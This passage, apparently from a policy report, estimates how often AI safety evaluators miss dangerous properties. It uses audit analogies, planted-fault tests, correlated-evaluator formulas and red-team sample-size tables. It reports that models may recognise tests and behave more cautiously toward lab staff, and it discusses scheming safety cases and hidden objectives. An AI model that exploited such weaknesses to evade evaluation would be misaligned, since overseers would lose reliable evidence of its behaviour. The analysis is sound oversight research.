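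The overseer can also be captured by the companies it oversees. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes reports that the three companies plan their own standards body, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself. Such a body could attract experts and start work quickly, but its members would be the companies whose evaluations it was supposed to make stricter.

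Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for evaluations from a fund that is financed by compulsory fees and governed without companies or evaluators. This would protect the fund from industry influence but not from the government, which can replace an overseer's board or cut its budget, as the PCAOB's recent history shows. The government can also stop collecting an embarrassing statistic, as CMS did with the hospital disparity rate.

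## What error rates to expect from AI safety evaluators

Nobody has measured how often AI safety evaluators miss a dangerous property in a real model. The planted-fault tests cover a few behaviours in models built for those tests, and METR's series of reviews covers one developer. Any figure for the field is therefore a judgement based on comparable cases. An estimate is still worth making because anyone who relies on a clean result already assumes some miss rate, usually without stating it.

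### Reasoning from similar cases

Reference-class reasoning means starting from what happened in similar cases and then adjusting for known differences. For example, someone estimating how long a new kitchen will take could ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took, then adjust for a larger room. Unlike a total from the builder's schedule, those times include delays that nobody would think to plan for.

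The weakness of estimating error rates from similar cases is that the answer depends on which cases are chosen. Someone who trusts AI evaluators could start from the Big Four's 8% deficiency rate in 2025, while a critic could start from the two thirds of serious deficiencies that hospital accreditors missed. Stein and colleagues suggest some criteria for choosing. They compared nine auditing regimes, including aircraft certification and medical software, by how uncertain the risks are, how much outsiders could be harmed, how costly it is to verify a claim and how sensitive the information is. They did not measure how well any of the regimes works, so their study provides no error rates.

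An adjustment can also easily count the same factor twice. Hospitals choose and pay their accreditors, so an estimate based on accreditors' error rates already includes the effect of that conflict of interest. Only differences between AI evaluators and the cases behind the estimate justify an adjustment.

### How often the evidence will be inadequate

A reasonable starting estimate of the error rate for AI safety evaluators is about 40% to 50%. Audit firms outside the global networks, where inspectors found 52% to 61% of audits deficient in 2024, are probably a closer comparison than the Big Four, which work to settled rules and face the same inspectors every year. Inspectors often choose audits because they look risky, which raises these rates, but evaluating a new frontier model is more like a risky audit than a random one.

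The small record of AI safety reviews fits this. METR found the evidence clearly insufficient in two of its five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes similar gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme. The external reviewers objected that the argument gave no operational evidence for its assumption that human reviewers and monitors would be effective, and that the pass mark for one set of tests was arbitrary and possibly too low.

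An outside evaluator can avoid some deficiencies by claiming less. METR wrote only that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to automate long research projects, a claim that takes less evidence than saying it definitely could not. A developer that wants to release a model needs a particular conclusion, so its staff have less freedom to weaken the claim.

Any such estimate also depends on how strict the inspector is. If inspectors required proof that a model's good behaviour was not merely a result of recognising the test, most current behavioural evaluations would probably fail inspection.

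### How often evaluators will miss a serious problem

Close to two thirds of fraud at large companies stayed hidden. Hospital accreditors missed a similar share of serious deficiencies, and Gujarat's ordinary auditors failed to report a similar share of excess pollution. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the three rates count different things. Researchers also tend to study checking that they already suspect is bad, so two thirds is probably worse than typical. Auditors working under Gujarat's reformed system missed as little as 14% of excess pollution.

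Evaluators did somewhat better in the planted-fault tests on AI models. An AI investigator missed 63% of hidden behaviours using conversation alone and just under half with the best tools, and one of four human teams missed a hidden objective. Together, these results suggest a starting estimate of about 50% for the miss rate.

There are reasons to expect AI safety evaluators to miss more problems than auditors do. Their methods are new, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current evaluations don't reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave. Evaluators also have to decide almost everything afresh, without the list of required procedures that auditors have.

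Poor access and short deadlines hide how a developer uses and changes its model, as well as how the model works. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the system she examined but wrong about the company. Outsiders might test the public product while the developer's staff use an internal version with broader permissions, or the developer might relax a filter after the test. More documents would not necessarily help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

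The model may also react to whoever is testing it. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit lab, that gave models the same tasks but changed who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models answered AI lab employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

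One reason to expect AI safety evaluators to miss fewer problems is that they can rerun a test exactly, which hospital inspectors cannot do. Rerunning removes misses due to chance, such as when a model happens to behave well once, but an evaluator who repeats a badly designed test will make the same mistake again. Some testers already repeat their work on a schedule. Desai describes a service, offered jointly by the US accountants' body AICPA and the AI agent certifier AIUC, that includes new technical tests every quarter.

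Automated checks can also cover far more than a sample. A financial auditor may test a control on 59 items, whereas Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Such coverage helps only with problems that the scan can detect.

Finally, many evaluators are experts who probably took the job because they worry about AI's dangers. They are unlikely to invent readings the way some of Gujarat's auditors apparently did, but their motivation could make them raise more false alarms.

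Nobody has measured most of these effects in AI. The advantages of reruns and automation may well outweigh the other effects for faults that are common and easy to trigger, but probably don't for faults that appear only in unusual situations, because the evaluator must first think of the situation. The effects roughly cancel for an average problem, so 50% remains a reasonable central estimate, with a wide range around it.

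### Internal and third-party evaluators

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) takes a much harder line on internal evaluators, calling self-evaluation by developers "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety. It argues that commercial pressure leads staff to confirm that a model is ready for launch instead of looking for failures, that familiarity makes them overlook problems, and that tests before release cannot reveal what happens afterwards. These are arguments rather than measurements, and the last applies equally to outside evaluators. Internal evaluators also have the most computing power, the longest access and the records of real use. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, maintains that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them.

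For the public, a problem that an evaluator finds but does not report is still a miss. Suppose internal staff find 60% of serious problems and their company discloses 80% of those. The public then learns of 48% of them, a miss rate of 52%. An outside team that finds 45% but reports 95% of those has a miss rate of 57%, almost the same. Internal staff's better access and an outside team's greater independence can therefore offset each other, and a user can't tell which evaluator is more reliable without knowing what share of problems each finds and what share of those are reported.

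The ranges below are judgements based on these comparisons. Each should contain the true average perhaps two times in three.

| Evaluator | Evidence inadequate for the conclusion | Serious problem missed or unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | 35–70% | 30–70% |
| Third party with ordinary access for days or weeks | 40–70% | 50–80% |
| Third party with deep access for months | 20–50% | 30–60% |

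The error rate in the last row is lower because long, deep access removes some causes of error, but evaluators still have to use judgement. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR had access to extensive private data and still found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

As with financial audits, neither column can be calculated from the other. For example, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report on automated research but judged the report's evidence inadequate.

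### What a clean result leaves behind

The miss rate matters to users mainly because it affects the remaining risk. The table applies the earlier formula, assuming no false alarms. A 20% miss rate would be lower than almost any measured so far, 50% is the central estimate above, and 67% is close to the rates found for fraud and hospitals.

| Share of models with a serious problem before testing | Remaining risk if evaluators miss 20% | If they miss 50% | If they miss 67% |
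|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 40.1% |

Prevalence again matters more than the miss rate over most of this table, and false alarms slightly increase the remaining risk. If 10% of models have a problem and evaluators miss half of those, 5.3% of the models that pass have a problem. If evaluators also flag a fifth of sound models, that share rises to 6.5%.

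METR believes the risk from Anthropic's models is low mainly because their abilities are limited. If that is right, material problems will become more common as models improve, and evaluators who miss the same share of them will leave more undetected. A good record with weaker models would then offer little reassurance about stronger ones.

### Adding a second evaluator

Two evaluators often share benchmarks, ideas about risk and information from the developer, so they tend to miss the same things. For example, METR repeated Anthropic's miscount of a staff survey.

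Let m be each evaluator's miss rate and ρ the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that the misses are unrelated and 1 means that the evaluators always miss the same problems. The share that both miss is:

joint misses = m² + ρ·m(1−m)

The first term is the share of problems both evaluators would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the additional share they both miss because their misses are correlated. With m = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the pair misses 0.25 + 0.125, or 37.5%. At 10% prevalence, the remaining risk is 5.3% after one clean result and 4.0% after clean results from both evaluators. If their misses were independent, two clean results would reduce it to 2.7%.

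This correlation could arise, for example, if a quarter of problems were obvious to every evaluator, a quarter were invisible to all of them, and each evaluator had an independent 50% chance of finding each of the rest. A third evaluator would then reduce the joint miss rate from 37.5% to about 31%, but no number of additional evaluators could reduce it below 25%. A developer in this position would do better to hire an evaluator who uses different methods than to hire more who use the same ones.

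No study appears to have measured ρ for AI evaluators, so 0.5 is only an illustration. In principle, ρ would be simple to measure by having two teams look for the same planted faults. If each team missed 20 of 40 faults, including 15 that both missed, the joint miss rate would be 37.5% and ρ would be 0.5.

### Objections to the estimates

Fraud alone is a poor basis for estimating how often AI safety evaluators will miss problems, because fraudsters hide things deliberately and most faulty AI models probably do not. But leaving fraud out barely changes the estimate, since hospital accreditors missed a similar share of deficiencies, most of which nobody seems to have been hiding.

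The fraud figure also has the two biases described earlier. It counts frauds that other people caught as caught by auditors, and it leaves out errors that auditors stopped before publication. These biases skew the figure in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so the range should be wider.

Nobody knows how common material problems are in AI systems, so nobody can give a single figure for the risk that remains after a clean evaluation. The miss rate is still useful because a clean result changes the odds of a problem by the same factor at any prevalence. If m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate, a clean result multiplies the odds by m/(1−f). For example, a clean result from an evaluator who misses half of problems and raises no false alarms halves the odds, whether they started at one to one or one to 99. Users who disagree about prevalence can each apply that factor to their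 own starting odds.

The prevalence and the miss rate need to be based on the same definition of a problem, or combining them will give a meaningless answer. If a problem means that a model would do something severely harmful in at least one realistic situation, prevalence among current frontier models may be very high, given what Anthropic found when it recreated its incidents. If it means that the model will cause a catastrophe this year, prevalence is presumably far lower.

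**An average miss rate can understate the risk of rare catastrophes.** This is the most serious of the three objections. Suppose half of dangerous properties are easy to trigger and evaluators miss 5% of them, while the other half are rare and evaluators miss 95%. The average miss rate is 50%. If the catastrophic properties are all rare and 10% of models have one, a clean result lowers the risk from 10% to only 9.5%, rather than to the 5.3% in the table.

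Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates where tests stop being informative. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The chance that a model passes all of them depends on how often it gives a harmful answer:

| Harmful answers | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
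| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A clean result is strong evidence against common misbehaviour but almost no evidence against very rare misbehaviour. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 items, too few to reliably catch a harmful answer that appears once in 100,000 replies. That answer would still appear about 10,000 times in a billion replies.

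Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat every prompt as a separate trial. Test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With 25 versions of each request and a correlation of only 0.1 between the answers, Kaur's formula reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones. The formula also assumes that the prompts resemble real use, and Kaur found that AdvBench and another popular test set differ markedly from ordinary users' questions. They might still resemble real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

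Evaluators can also have an expert search for harmful behaviour instead of running more fixed prompts. Kaur imagines an expert who can draw out this behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that expert tries and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to achieve the same reduction if the dangerous model misbehaved once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one half as often. However, the expert's success rates are hypothetical, and an expert who had never thought of the dangerous situation would succeed much less often.

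The table of remaining risk is therefore safest to use for problems that evaluators know how to provoke. Users need a separate miss rate for a rare catastrophic failure. If no feasible test could provide one, Kaur recommends that the developer say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

### What evaluators would have to publish

Each guess in these estimates corresponds to something that evaluators, or the bodies that oversee them, could measure.

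| Current guess | What would replace it |
|---|---|
| Share of evaluations with inadequate evidence | Inspections of a random sample of evaluations against a published standard |
| Miss rate | Results on models with planted faults, separately for common and rare faults |
| False alarm rate | Results on sound models mixed in with the faulty ones |
| Correlation between evaluators | Several teams' results on the same set of models |
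| Prevalence | The share of past models in which anyone later found a serious problem, including after a clean result |

The prevalence figure would be a minimum, for the same reason that restatements are a minimum count of wrong accounts. The other figures can be obtained. Kaur points out that AI labs routinely build models known to have a dangerous ability, which could be used to check their tests, but almost never report how often the tests detect it. Without that detection rate, a reader cannot tell whether a clean result means that the model is safe or that the test doesn't work. If models recognise tests, the measured rate will also be too high unless the reference model recognises them as well as the models being evaluated do.

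Evaluators would also need to publish exact counts and state what they are counting. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to users. Among nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harm. Evaluators would also need to count a hundred messages from an expert attacker as one attempt if each message builds on the last.

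Suppose an evaluator examined 40 models with planted faults and 40 sound ones, without knowing which were which, and published that it missed 12 of the faults and wrongly flagged three sound models. Its miss rate would be 30% and its false alarm rate 7.5%, so a clean result would cut the odds of a similar fault to about a third of what they were. With only 40 faulty models, the true miss rate could be from 17% to 47%. Estimating it to within about ten percentage points would take 80 to 100 faulty models, and AuditBench already has 56.
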